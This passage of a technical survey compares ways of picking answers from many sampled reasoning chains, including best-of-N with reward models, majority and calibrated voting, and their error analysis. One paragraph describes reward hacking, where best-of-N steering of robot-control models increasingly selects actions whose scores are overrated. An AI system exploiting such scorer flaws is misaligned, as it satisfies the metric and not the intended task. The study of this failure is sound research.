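Yu and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to unusual answers. A reward model's scores are less reliable for text unlike its training data. The number of unusual answers grows with N, and some of them get high scores for features, such as formatting, that have little to do with correctness.

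To test this explanation, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the generator's ordinary GSM8K answers. The network's prediction error is large for unusual answers, so subtracting a multiple of it from the score makes them less likely to be selected. With this correction, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. Choosing the most typical answer, without using the reward score, gave 80.3% at N = 512. In large pools, selecting by typicality alone was much more accurate than selecting by the reward score alone, and combining the two improved on typicality by less than a percentage point.

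PRMs can also fail when N is large. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) tested them with diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. When each chain was scored by the mean of its PRM scores, best-of-N accuracy stayed near that of a single sample and dipped at high N. Majority voting and selection with an ORM kept improving over the same range.

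The same work shows that better coverage doesn't improve accuracy when selection is the limiting factor. When another PRM discarded candidates during generation, a gentler way of discarding them raised pass@8 from 67.3% to 77.9%, but the accuracy of the PRM's final choice stayed near 66%. An ORM choosing among eight independent samples reached 75.1%. On 88% of problems with both right and wrong candidates, this PRM gave the right ones a higher average score, but a wrong candidate is still selected if it scores higher than every right one.

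Gan and colleagues averaged best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 over five values of N from 8 to 128. For a Qwen3 model trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, selecting chains with a PRM trained only on human step labels gave an average accuracy of 46.0%, compared with 51.6% for a single chain. With the other five generators, selection with the same PRM was more accurate than a single chain. An average over N doesn't show where the decline began, or whether selection with the PRM was already less accurate than a single chain at N = 8.

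The pattern also appears in robot-control models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as N grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. It also tested soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. At N = 75 this helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing the task and avoiding safety violations.

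### Lightman and colleagues' experiment with 1,860 chains

The best-known evidence that accuracy under PRM selection keeps improving with N comes from Lightman and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned their large generator, PRM and ORM from the base version of GPT-4, after training it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. Their human-labelled dataset, PRM800K, included solutions to 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, so they kept the remaining 500 for testing, now known as the MATH500 benchmark.

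Lightman and colleagues trained the PRM on PRM800K and the ORM on a set about ten times as large, made up of 100 solutions per problem that a program had graded by their final answers. They didn't train the ORM on PRM800K alone because they had deliberately filled that dataset with convincing wrong solutions, which would have given the ORM an unrepresentative sample of the generator's output.

They then sampled 1,860 chains for each test problem, or 930,000 in total.

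| Selection method | Accuracy with 1,860 chains | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% | 391 |
| ORM | 72.4% | 362 |
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 348 |

Choosing answers with the process reward model (PRM) gave higher final-answer accuracy than using an outcome reward model (ORM) or majority voting at every N plotted, and the PRM's lead grew with N. The ORM was only slightly better than majority voting.

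Lightman and colleagues also divided the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them, and found the PRM ahead of the ORM in every group. On the easiest fifth, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as N grew, while the PRM's held steady. Extra chains can help little on easy problems, because even a small pool almost always contains a correct chain, but they also add wrong chains that the scorer may rank highest. Larger pools helped most on the hardest fifth, where correct chains are rare.

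The main comparison can't show that step labels caused the PRM's lead, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues removed this difference in a second experiment. They trained smaller models, with about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4, and used the large PRM in place of human labellers. On each training set, which had between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, they trained one small PRM on the large PRM's step labels, one small ORM on its verdicts on whole solutions, and another small ORM on final-answer grades.

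In best-of-500 selection, the small PRM selected correct answers most often at every training-set size. The ORM trained on the large PRM's judgments did better than the one trained on final-answer grades, probably because those grades count a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

These curves were measured under favourable conditions. The large PRM was trained on human-labelled solutions from the same large generator whose solutions it later scored. Lightman and colleagues also repeatedly selected for labelling the wrong solutions that the current PRM scored highest. Such training targets the overrated chains that make accuracy fall as N grows. A PRM trained on ordinary solutions from another generator may not select correct answers as reliably at N = 1,860.

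### Single problems behind the average

A benchmark's accuracy curve is an average of the curves for its individual problems, which have different shapes. Rakhsha and colleagues examined individual problems from the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They sampled a pool of 1,400 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B and scored them with ArmoRM, a general reward model.

On question 647, a single solution was right 30% of the time. Best-of-N raised accuracy considerably, but it stayed below 80% even for large N. The scores of right and wrong solutions overlapped, so the outcome still depended on which solutions were sampled.

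For about 175 of 500 problems, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being right, so running it again with new pools of samples would change the result on many problems. If each of the 175 had a 50% chance, the number solved would have a standard deviation of 6.6, or 1.3 points of accuracy on the whole set. *Majority of the Bests* uses this remaining randomness to build a selection method that combines scores with a vote.

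### Drawing the curve from a stored pool

One large pool is enough to estimate accuracy at every smaller N. Suppose the pool for a problem holds M chains, ranked by score from 1 (highest) to M. If we draw n of them at random without replacement, the chain at rank i wins when the draw includes it and leaves out all chains ranked above it. The other n − 1 chains must then come from the M − i chains below it, so

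probability that rank i wins = C(M − i, n − 1) / C(M, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Best-of-n accuracy for the problem is the sum of these probabilities over all correct chains, and the benchmark's accuracy is the average over problems. This gives the exact average over all possible subsets, so drawing random subsets is unnecessary.

For example, a scorer might rank a pool of four chains, from best to worst, as wrong, right, right, wrong. With n = 2, there are six possible pairs, and the scorer selects the higher-ranked chain in each. It selects the first chain in three pairs, the second in two and the third in one, so it selects a right chain in three of the six.

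| n | Rank 1 (wrong) | Rank 2 (right) | Rank 3 (right) | Rank 4 (wrong) | Best-of-n accuracy | Pass@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Best-of-n accuracy falls to zero while pass@n rises to 1. Both curves can share one plot because pass@n can be computed from the same pool of M sampled chains as 1 − C(M − c, n) / C(M, n), where c is the number of correct chains.

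For large pools, the binomial coefficients become enormous. A program can avoid computing them by starting with n/M, the probability for rank 1, and multiplying by (M − i − n + 1)/(M − i) to get from rank i to rank i + 1. Chains with equal scores should split their combined probability equally so that the result doesn't depend on the order in which they were stored. Majority voting requires drawing random subsets, because its result doesn't depend on a ranking.

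The curve is least reliable at the largest values of n. When n equals the pool size M, there is only one possible subset, so each problem contributes a single success or failure. At n = M/2, the top-ranked chain is selected in half of all subsets, so the estimate can depend heavily on whether that one chain is correct. Sampling a pool several times larger than the largest N of interest reduces this noise.

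Repeated subsampling can also make the curve look more certain than it is. Lightman and colleagues show the variation across subsamples for N up to 1,000. But two random subsamples of 1,000 from 1,860 chains share 54% of their chains on average, so they differ less than two newly generated sets of 1,000 would.

A smoothed curve can hide a small decline in accuracy at the largest N, which is another reason to look at the individual points. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 chains per problem from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and drew smoothed best-of-N curves, with markers for the raw results.

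### Error bars and paired comparisons

The test problems are themselves a sample, which usually adds more uncertainty to the measured accuracy than the variation between subsets of chains. For accuracy a on K problems, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/K). At 78% on 500 problems, this is about 1.9 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 74% to 82%.

Small competition sets are much noisier. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each one is worth 3.3 points, and the standard error at 20% accuracy is 7.3 points. When Zhang and colleagues ran best-of-64 with chains from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, nine of their PRMs scored either 20.0% or 23.3% on AIME 2024, or six or seven correct answers. They weighted AIME equally with five other benchmarks in the average, so one AIME problem moved it by almost 0.6 points. Two of the PRMs averaged 55.2% and 54.9%, a difference of about half the effect of one AIME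 problem.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compares ways of scoring chains in best-of-8 selection on AIME 2025. Accuracy was 13.3% using the last step's score, 16.7% using either the mean or the minimum of the step scores, and 20.0% using their product. These percentages correspond to four, five and six problems solved, too few to rank the scoring rules.

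Two methods tested on the same problems should be compared in pairs, using only the problems where their outcomes differ. Lightman and colleagues' PRM solved 29 more problems than their ORM, a lead of 5.8 percentage points. Treating the two results as if they came from separate sets of problems gives a standard error of 2.7 points for this difference. If the PRM alone solved 45 problems and the ORM alone solved 16 (invented counts that match the 29-problem lead), the paired standard error would be √61, or about 7.8 problems, which is 1.6 points.

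A best-of-N estimate from a stored pool gives each problem a fraction instead of a success or failure, so counting differing outcomes no longer works. The bootstrap still works. It draws 500 problems with replacement from the original 500, computes both methods' accuracy on the draw, records the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form an interval. The same procedure can compare two points on one curve, such as N = 16 and N = 64. Their separate error bars can overlap widely even when nearly every problem has the same or better accuracy at N = 64.

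### What a larger N costs

Doubling N doubles the number of chains to generate and score, but each doubling usually adds less accuracy than the one before. In the pass/fail example, going from four chains to eight adds 6.5 points, and going from eight to 16 adds 0.9.

The PRM has to process every token of every chain, although scoring a chain takes little compute compared with generating it. At 500 tokens per chain, best-of-16 on 500 problems means generating and scoring four million tokens. *TrajSelector* (2025) notes that common PRMs have about 7 billion parameters, nearly as many as the generators, and that running one alongside the generator adds substantially to the compute required. It proposes a scorer with 0.6 billion parameters instead.

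Cao and colleagues found that accuracy flattened as ordinary sampling used more tokens. The same number of tokens might improve accuracy more if the generator branched into two continuations only where it was uncertain about the next token. This method reached 57.4% on MATH with 2,988 tokens, while ordinary sampling needed 4,338 tokens for 57.2%.

Adding a second generator can raise accuracy less than expected, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that mixing chains from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B raised accuracy on MATH by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if the models' failures were independent.

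Repeated scoring helps less when judges make the same mistakes. Iyengar compared a majority vote of nine calls with a single call to a randomly chosen language-model judge. On MATH500, the extra calls changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points, because a third of the wrong answers were rated correct by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine calls raised accuracy by 1.2 points at N = 4 and 4.8 points at N = 64.

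### Choosing N

The most direct way to choose N is to plot the best-of-N accuracy curve on held-out problems with reference answers, using the same generator, scorer and aggregation rule as in the final test. If the curve levels off, the smallest N within the error bars of the plateau is enough. In the pass/fail example, that would be N = 8. If the curve falls, N should be no larger than its value at the peak. The highest point of a noisy curve is partly due to chance, so it predicts test accuracy poorly. A slightly smaller N uses less compute and gives the scorer fewer chains to overrate.

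Plotting pass@N beside the best-of-N curve helps show what would improve accuracy. A wide gap between the two means a better scorer would help. If pass@N is low and best-of-N stays close to it, more chains or a better generator would help.

Extrapolating accuracy from small pilots is risky. Iyengar fitted a model of selection to pilots that typically had 8 to 64 samples per problem, and used it to divide a budget between generators, samples and scoring. The model's accuracy forecasts were sometimes off by more than 10 points, but most errors affected all the options alike, so the resulting allocations still came within 0.8 points of the best available on new problems.

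The forecasts were less dependable for selection by top score. On a set of software-repair tasks, the fitted model's average error was 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for a simple power law. A pilot contains few of the very high scores that determine accuracy at large N, so it is safer to measure accuracy up to the N that will be used.

N can also vary from problem to problem. With a scorer that only passes or rejects, sampling can stop at the first pass, because later passing chains are no more likely to be right. In Iyengar's simulations with programming problems, this saved 5 to 25% of the budget with almost no loss of accuracy. Using the saved budget on problems that still had no passing chain raised accuracy by about 0.6 points. With graded scores, a later chain can always score higher than the current best, so stopping early requires a score threshold, which must be tested separately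 on held-out problems.

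## Picking one chain or holding a vote

Best-of-N picks the chain with the highest PRM score, whereas a vote uses the answers from all the sampled chains. Voting is usually more accurate when the PRM often gives its top score to a wrong chain. When the top-scoring chain is usually correct, voting helps little and can lower accuracy.

### Four decisions from one pool

Suppose a pool holds four chains. One answers 12 and scores 0.90. The other three answer 15 and score 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50.

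| Method | 12 | 15 | Returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N (highest score) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 12 |
| Majority voting (number of chains) | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Plain weighted voting (sum of scores) | 0.90 | 1.65 | 15 |
| Calibrated voting (sum of logit(score) − logit(0.6)) | 1.79 | −0.61 | 12 |

The logit of a score s is log(s/(1 − s)), where log is the natural logarithm. It is 0 for a score of 0.5 and 2.20 for 0.90. Subtracting logit(0.6) gives a weight of 0 to a chain scored 0.6 and a negative weight to any chain scored lower. The three chains that answer 15 have weights of 0, −0.20 and −0.41, so two of them lower that answer's total. In plain weighted voting, even a very low score adds to an answer's total, so nineteen chains with the same answer, each scored 0.05, would outvote one scored 0.90.

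Probability theory supports the calibrated result if each score is the true chance that its chain is right, the chains are independent, and 12 and 15 are the only possible answers. For 12 to be right, the first chain must be right and the other three wrong, which has a relative probability of 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.081. For 15, the relative probability is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.0165, so 12 is about five times as likely.

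### Majority voting against PRMs

Real PRM scores are less dependable than that. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared best-of-N with majority voting on the same chains from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For best-of-N, they scored each chain by multiplying its step scores.

| Method | N = 8, seven benchmarks | N = 64, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@N (ceiling) | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| Majority voting | 66.2 | 56.3 |
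| Nine other PRMs | 61.6 to 64.9 | 45.7 to 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 68.9 | 60.5 |

Seven of the nine other PRMs were existing public models, and Zhang and colleagues trained the remaining two on public datasets. All nine did worse than majority voting at both values of N. At N = 8, this was true whether chains were ranked by the product, the minimum or the last score, and none of the nine exceeded 65.6. The multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU STEM, accounts for part of the gap. Skywork-PRM-7B, for example, trails majority voting by an average of 1.4 points across all seven benchmarks but by only 0.6 without MMLU STEM.

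The 7B and 72B PRMs that Zhang and colleagues developed with filtered labels both beat majority voting at N = 8. At N = 64 the 7B model scored 0.2 points below majority voting, but this gap depends on a few problems. On AMC 2023, a competition set where each problem is worth 2.5 points, the 7B model solved four fewer problems than majority voting. Without that set it would lead by 1.7 points. The ORM's lead over the 72B PRM also depends on a few problems. The ORM solved four more of the 30 AIME problems and would trail by about a point without them.

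The two columns cover different sets of benchmarks, so they don't show how accuracy changes as N grows. Even the results on shared benchmarks are hard to compare. On Minerva Math, majority voting scored 41.2% with eight chains and 34.6% with 64. Extra votes alone would rarely cause such a large drop, so something else in the set-up may have changed.

### The best weights in theory

If majority voting can beat a PRM's first choice, the scores may still be useful in a vote. The question is how much weight each chain should get. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the weights by asking which answer is most probable given all the chains and scores:

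1. Treat every candidate answer as equally likely before seeing the pool. The most probable answer is then the one that best explains the observed chains and scores.
2. Assume that, given the right answer, the generator writes each chain independently of the others. Assume also that a chain's score depends only on that chain and on the right answer. The probability of the whole pool is then a product with one factor per chain, and its logarithm is a sum.
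3. Suppose that the right answer is a. Every chain that answers a is then right, and every other chain is wrong. The generator reaches the right answer with probability q, and each of the d − 1 wrong answers with probability (1 − q)/(d − 1), where d is the number of different answers in the pool. Let f₁(s) be the probability density of score s among right chains, and f₀(s) its density among wrong ones. A chain that answers a adds log q + log f₁(s) to the sum. Any other chain adds log((1 − q)/(d − 1)) + log f₀(s).
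4. Subtract the sum that would result if every chain were wrong. It is the same for every candidate a, so the ranking doesn't change. The chains with other answers cancel out, and each chain that answers a keeps the weight

w(s) = log(f₁(s)/f₀(s)) + log(q(d − 1)/(1 − q))

The procedure adds up these weights for each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

The first term is a log-likelihood ratio. If a score of 0.90 is six times as common among right chains as among wrong ones, this term is log 6, or 1.79. If the score is more common among wrong chains, the term is negative.

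The second term reflects the generator's reliability on the problem and is the same for every chain. It is positive when the generator reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If the scores carry no information, the first term is zero, and the rule becomes majority voting when the second term is positive. When the second term is negative, the rule instead returns the least common answer, because in this model the right answer is then the rarest.

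When each score is exactly the probability that its chain is right, the weight simplifies to logit(s) + log(d − 1), which is zero at s = 1/d. With only two answers, as in the example, a chain adds to its answer's total if it scores above 0.5 and subtracts from it if it scores below 0.5. The answer 12 then totals 2.20 and the answer 15 totals 0.61, so 12 still wins.

The independence assumptions are the weakest part of the argument, and Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions simplify the real dependencies. If three chains contain the same misreading of the problem, the PRM may overrate all three for the same reason, and the sum counts one mistake three times. Generators also tend to produce one wrong answer more often than others, whereas the derivation treats all wrong answers as equally likely. The theorem therefore identifies the best vote in a simplified model, and experiments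 are needed to show whether that vote beats best-of-N on real chains.

### Calibrated voting in practice

For a new problem, f₁, f₀ and q are unknown. Kuang and colleagues estimated the weights from calibration problems with reference answers, in three ways:

- Density voting smooths the scores of right and wrong chains into two curves, uses them as f₁ and f₀, and estimates q for each new problem from its PRM scores.
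- Logit voting uses the weight logit(s) − logit(b).
- Linear voting uses the weight s − b.

For the last two, they chose the offset b that gave the highest accuracy on the calibration problems.

The study tested five generators with seven PRMs and published detailed results for five of the PRMs. The table shows accuracy with 32 chains per problem, averaged over the generators. The problems come from the MATH training set, and 1,000 of them were used for calibration.

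| PRM | Majority voting | Best-of-N | Plain weighted voting | Logit voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | 55.8 | 51.3 | 56.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.8 | 60.8 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 55.8 | 57.2 | 58.2 | 61.2 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 55.8 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 60.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 57.5 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Logit voting beat best-of-N with every PRM, but by only 0.6 and 1.3 points with the two PRMs that were best at picking a single chain. With the weakest PRM, logit voting avoided the large loss from best-of-N and was about as accurate as a plain majority vote.

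Majority voting doesn't use the PRM, so its accuracy should be the same in every row. It is 1.7 points higher for Skywork-PRM-1.5B because the figures for two of the five generators differ. That row probably uses different chains or problems for those generators, so comparing methods within a row is safer than comparing this PRM with the others.

Kuang and colleagues also sampled 112 chains per problem for MATH500. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, majority voting reached 53.3%, best-of-N 59.1% and logit voting 59.8%. These figures are lower than those for 32 chains, but the problems also differed. MATH500 consists of test problems, whereas the 32-chain experiment used training problems, which some of the models may have learned from, so the comparison doesn't show that more chains reduce accuracy.

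The gain also varied widely between generators. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, logit voting beat plain weighted voting by 5.1 and 6.5 points for the two DeepSeek generators, but by less than a point for the two Qwen generators, and it was 0.1 points worse for Mistral-7B. Majority voting reached only about 52% with the DeepSeek generators, which is surprisingly low for reasoning models. If a token limit cut off many of their chains, those without an answer could have formed a large group that negative weights kept from winning. In that case, removing those chains before the vote might have produced much of the same gain.

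In the conference version of the paper, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed how they drew the calibration problems and repeated each test three times. Best-of-N accuracy rose to 52.7% with the first PRM in the table and 61.8% with the second. Majority voting rose to 57.1%, and logit voting with the second PRM rose to 63.3%. The order of the methods for the second PRM stayed the same.

Density voting follows the theorem most closely but did worse than the simpler formulas. Its accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was 58.5%. Accuracy rose to about 62.5% when Kuang and colleagues used the reference answers to supply either the true score distributions or the true q for each problem, and to 65.8% when they supplied both. The best weights differ greatly from problem to problem, and an attempt to predict them with another model failed.

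### The cost and risks of calibration

Calibration can reduce the number of chains needed later. On the MATH training problems, averaged over all 35 pairs of generator and PRM, logit voting overtook plain weighted voting with 37.1% of the computation, or about 12 chains instead of 32. Calibrating on 1,000 problems with 32 chains each requires 32,000 chains. Using 20 fewer chains per problem makes up for this after about 1,600 problems, not counting the work of obtaining reference answers.

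The offset b may carry over to other subjects. Kuang and colleagues calibrated on one of eleven subjects, such as law or chemistry, and tested on the other ten, using 16 chains per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Logit voting averaged 58.2% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for plain weighted voting and 57.0% for best-of-N. Each calibration used only about 50 questions, but the gain was small.

Kuang and colleagues argue that negative weights are necessary because the best b was above zero for every generator. For logit voting this proves little, since b can only lie between 0 and 1. Linear voting is a better test, because its b can also be negative, and setting b to zero makes it identical to plain weighted voting. Its best b was also positive for every generator.

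Negative weights can make the vote favor a worse answer when every chain has a low score. Suppose b is 0.6, three chains end in 15 with scores of 0.50, and one ends in 9 with a score of 0.40. The total for 15 is 3 × (−0.41), or −1.22, and the total for 9 is −0.81. The vote returns 9, although it has fewer chains and a lower score. This error is most likely on hard problems. One safeguard is to use plain weighted voting whenever every answer has a negative total.

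### A vote among many small best-of-N runs

Rakhsha and colleagues found a way to combine scores and votes without calibration. Their method, Majority of the Bests, starts from a pool of N chains that the reward model has already scored:

1. Draw m chains from the pool at random, with replacement.
2. Record the answer of the highest-scoring chain in the draw.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 10,000.
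4. Return the answer recorded most often.

This takes almost no computation, because it generates and scores no new chains. An exact formula can also replace the random draws. If k is a chain's position when the pool is sorted from the lowest score to the highest, its probability of winning a draw is

(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m

The method is therefore a weighted vote in which each chain's weight depends only on its rank. In the four-chain example with m = 2, the chain that answers 12 wins 44% of the draws and the three that answer 15 win the other 56%, so the method returns 15. With m = 3, the chain that answers 12 wins 58% of the draws, so the method returns 12. With m = 1, every chain has the same weight, so the method is majority voting.

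When m equals N, the top chain appears in at least 63% of the draws and wins each of them, so the method always agrees with best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues recommend a much smaller m, such as the square root of N. For N = 128 this gives m = 11, and the top chain then has a weight of 8.3%, the tenth-best chain 4.0%, and a chain in the middle of the ranking less than 0.01%. A wrong chain with an extremely high score can win alone only if the other high-scoring chains disagree with each other. Rakhsha and colleagues also tested choosing m automatically, which performed about as well as using the square root.

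The comparison covered five benchmarks, three generators and two reward models. Majority of the Bests beat best-of-N in 25 of these 30 set-ups. The table shows three of the set-ups, with 128 chains per problem.

| Set-up | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Weighted voting | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | 51.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
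| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | 77.7 | 76.2 | 54.9 | 77.4 |

Weighted voting did very badly on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, possibly because the reward model's raw scores can be negative, and each vote with a negative score lowers an answer's total. Ranks avoid this problem. Both reward models in the table score whole answers, so these results don't show how much the method would gain with a PRM.

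Majority of the Bests works when the right answer wins more of the small draws of m chains than any other answer, even if it wins well under half of them. Suppose the right answer wins 40% and no wrong answer wins more than 20%. Best-of-m would be right 40% of the time, while Majority of the Bests would almost always be right with a large enough pool. But if one wrong answer won 45%, Majority of the Bests would almost always be wrong. Best-of-N on the full pool is also better when the generator rarely finds the right answer but the scores are accurate, because most small draws then contain no chain with the right answer.

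### Hybrid votes

*Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) proposes two other ways to combine a PRM with a vote. One, Hybrid Majority Reward voting, accepts the most common answer if at least half of the chains reach it, and otherwise uses best-of-N. In the four-chain example it returns 15.

Weighted Reward-Frequency voting rates each answer by the mean score of its chains and the number of chains that reach it. It rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the answers becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then averages the two. In the example, 12 has the higher mean score and 15 has more chains, so both get 0.5 and the vote is tied. With only two answers, this happens whenever each leads on one measure. A clearly bad chain can then decide between them, even if it gives a third answer. For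 example, a fifth chain that answers 20 with a score of 0.20 would raise the rescaled mean score of 15 from 0 to 0.5, and 15 would win by 0.75 to 0.5.

Han and colleagues tested both hybrid votes with three PRMs and up to 128 chains per problem, on MATH500 and 400 problems from GSM-Plus. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as generator, both hybrid votes beat majority voting and best-of-N for all three PRMs. With GPT-4o as generator, majority voting did much worse on GSM-Plus than best-of-N with two of the PRMs, and there the hybrid votes did not improve on best-of-N.

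Their analysis of MATH500 also shows why the differences between methods are often small. For more than half of the 500 problems, all 128 chains from the Qwen generator were right, and for about 100 problems none were. The selection method could therefore affect fewer than 150 problems. Majority voting reliably found the right answer when more than 60 chains reached it, but often failed when fewer than 20 did. Best-of-N solved some of those harder problems but missed some that majority voting got right.

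### When a vote adds little

Voting brought only small gains in *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which trains PRMs on Monte Carlo labels after reducing their noise. Ding and colleagues compared best-of-N with plain weighted voting on four mathematics benchmarks, using eight chains from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| PRM and chain score | Best-of-8 | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN-Base, minimum | 69.1 | 69.3 |
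| SCAN-Base, last | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| SCAN-Pro, minimum | 70.1 | 70.2 |
| SCAN-Pro, last | 68.9 | 69.3 |

Majority voting reached 68.7%. Weighted voting never lowered the average, but on OlympiadBench it reduced accuracy with the best PRM from 47.7% to 46.7%.

Lightman and colleagues reported in 2023 that weighted voting did not noticeably improve on best-of-N selection with their PRM. They gave no figures for weighted voting, but best-of-N beat majority voting by 8.6 points with 1,860 chains. The results of Kuang and colleagues suggest that the size of this lead affects whether weighted voting helps. Their two experiments, with 32 and 112 chains, give ten comparisons between best-of-N and plain weighted voting. In the three where best-of-N beat majority voting by at least 5 points, plain weighted voting was 1.2 to 1.9 points worse than best-of-N. In the other seven, best-of-N led majority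 voting by at most 2 points or trailed it, and plain weighted voting was 0.7 to 5.8 points better than best-of-N.

In plain weighted voting, two chains that share an answer and score 0.50 each outweigh a single chain that scores 0.90 for a different answer. This helps when the PRM's top scores are unreliable, but it discards useful information when they are accurate.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on whether the chains' final answers can be grouped, and then on whether held-out problems with reference answers are available.

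| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Answers can be grouped, no scorer available | Majority voting |
| Answers can be grouped, no held-out problems | Majority of the Bests with m near √N, or plain weighted voting if all scores lie between 0 and 1 |
| Answers can be grouped, held-out problems available | The most accurate method on those problems, including logit voting |
| Answers can't be grouped | Best-of-N, or a knockout between chains |

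If best-of-N beats majority voting by 5 points or more on the held-out problems, plain weighted voting is unlikely to help, which leaves best-of-N and logit voting. If best-of-N is only slightly ahead or behind, a vote that uses the scores is the better starting point. The offset b needs to be calibrated on different problems from those used to compare the methods. When methods that use a scorer are too close to tell apart, best-of-N is a reasonable choice because it is the simplest.

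A vote selects an answer, but users often want to see a solution too. The procedure can then return the highest-scoring chain that reaches the winning answer.

Proofs, essays and most programs have no short final answer to group. If every chain counts as a different answer, majority voting ends in an N-way tie, while plain weighted voting, logit voting and Majority of the Bests all return the highest-scoring chain, just as best-of-N does. Comparing chains directly needs no grouping. Zhang and colleagues tested a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview as judge, it reached 67.6% on their seven benchmarks at N = 8, the same as their 7B PRM and 1.4 points above majority voting. Those benchmarks have short answers, so the tournament's accuracy on proofs or essays could be quite different.

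## Changing the generator or the subject

A PRM that selects well from one pool of chains can do worse than a majority vote on another. PRMs learn from particular generators' chains on particular subjects, mostly school and competition mathematics. A new generator may divide its reasoning differently, or write in a style that was rare in the PRM's training data and scores low for that reason alone. A stronger generator makes fewer obvious slips, so the errors in its wrong chains are harder to spot. In a new subject, the PRM may also lack the necessary knowledge. For example, a chain about contract law can draw valid conclusions from a rule that doesn't exist, and a PRM can't catch that error without knowledge of the law.

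### Stronger generators

A stronger generator makes voting more accurate but can make a PRM less accurate. Suppose a generator solves a problem 60% of the time, and a PRM passes 90% of correct chains and 20% of wrong ones. A passed chain is then correct 87% of the time. If the generator's errors are subtler and the PRM passes 60% of wrong chains, that share falls to 69%. A majority vote among many chains would almost always be correct, because most of them reach the correct answer.

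In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues repeated their best-of-8 comparison with a larger generator, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. The last column of the table averages the scores on all benchmarks except MMLU STEM.

| Method | All seven benchmarks | MMLU STEM | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 70.2 | 84.9 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.9 | 76.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 70.7 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
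| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 70.8 | 80.1 | 69.3 |
| Knockout judged by QwQ-32B-Preview | 70.3 | 73.6 | 69.7 |
| Pass@8 | 77.5 | 95.3 | 74.5 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 7B PRM has trouble supervising a 72B generator, but its overall deficit comes from the multiple-choice questions of MMLU STEM, where it went from 0.7 points ahead of majority voting with the smaller generator to 8.5 points behind with the 72B one. On the other six benchmarks, the 7B PRM matched the 72B PRM and beat majority voting by 1.0 point, not far below its 1.5-point lead with the smaller generator.

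The PRM's size can't fully explain this, because RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B reached 84.6% on the same questions. Weak scientific knowledge may contribute, but the QwQ judge, which did best on the other six benchmarks, did even worse here. The answer format may also be a cause. If the grader couldn't extract the answer letter from some chains, voting could skip them, while a PRM or a judge could still choose one.

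### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 22,700 tokens per chain on AIME 2025. In a trace that long, the model may try a substitution, abandon it, start again, and correct an arithmetic slip.

Wrong steps are harder to define in reasoning chains that contain abandoned approaches or corrected errors. An abandoned approach may contain no false statement, and an error does no harm once a later step has corrected it. Human labels rarely cover such cases because the PRM800K labellers usually stopped at the first error.

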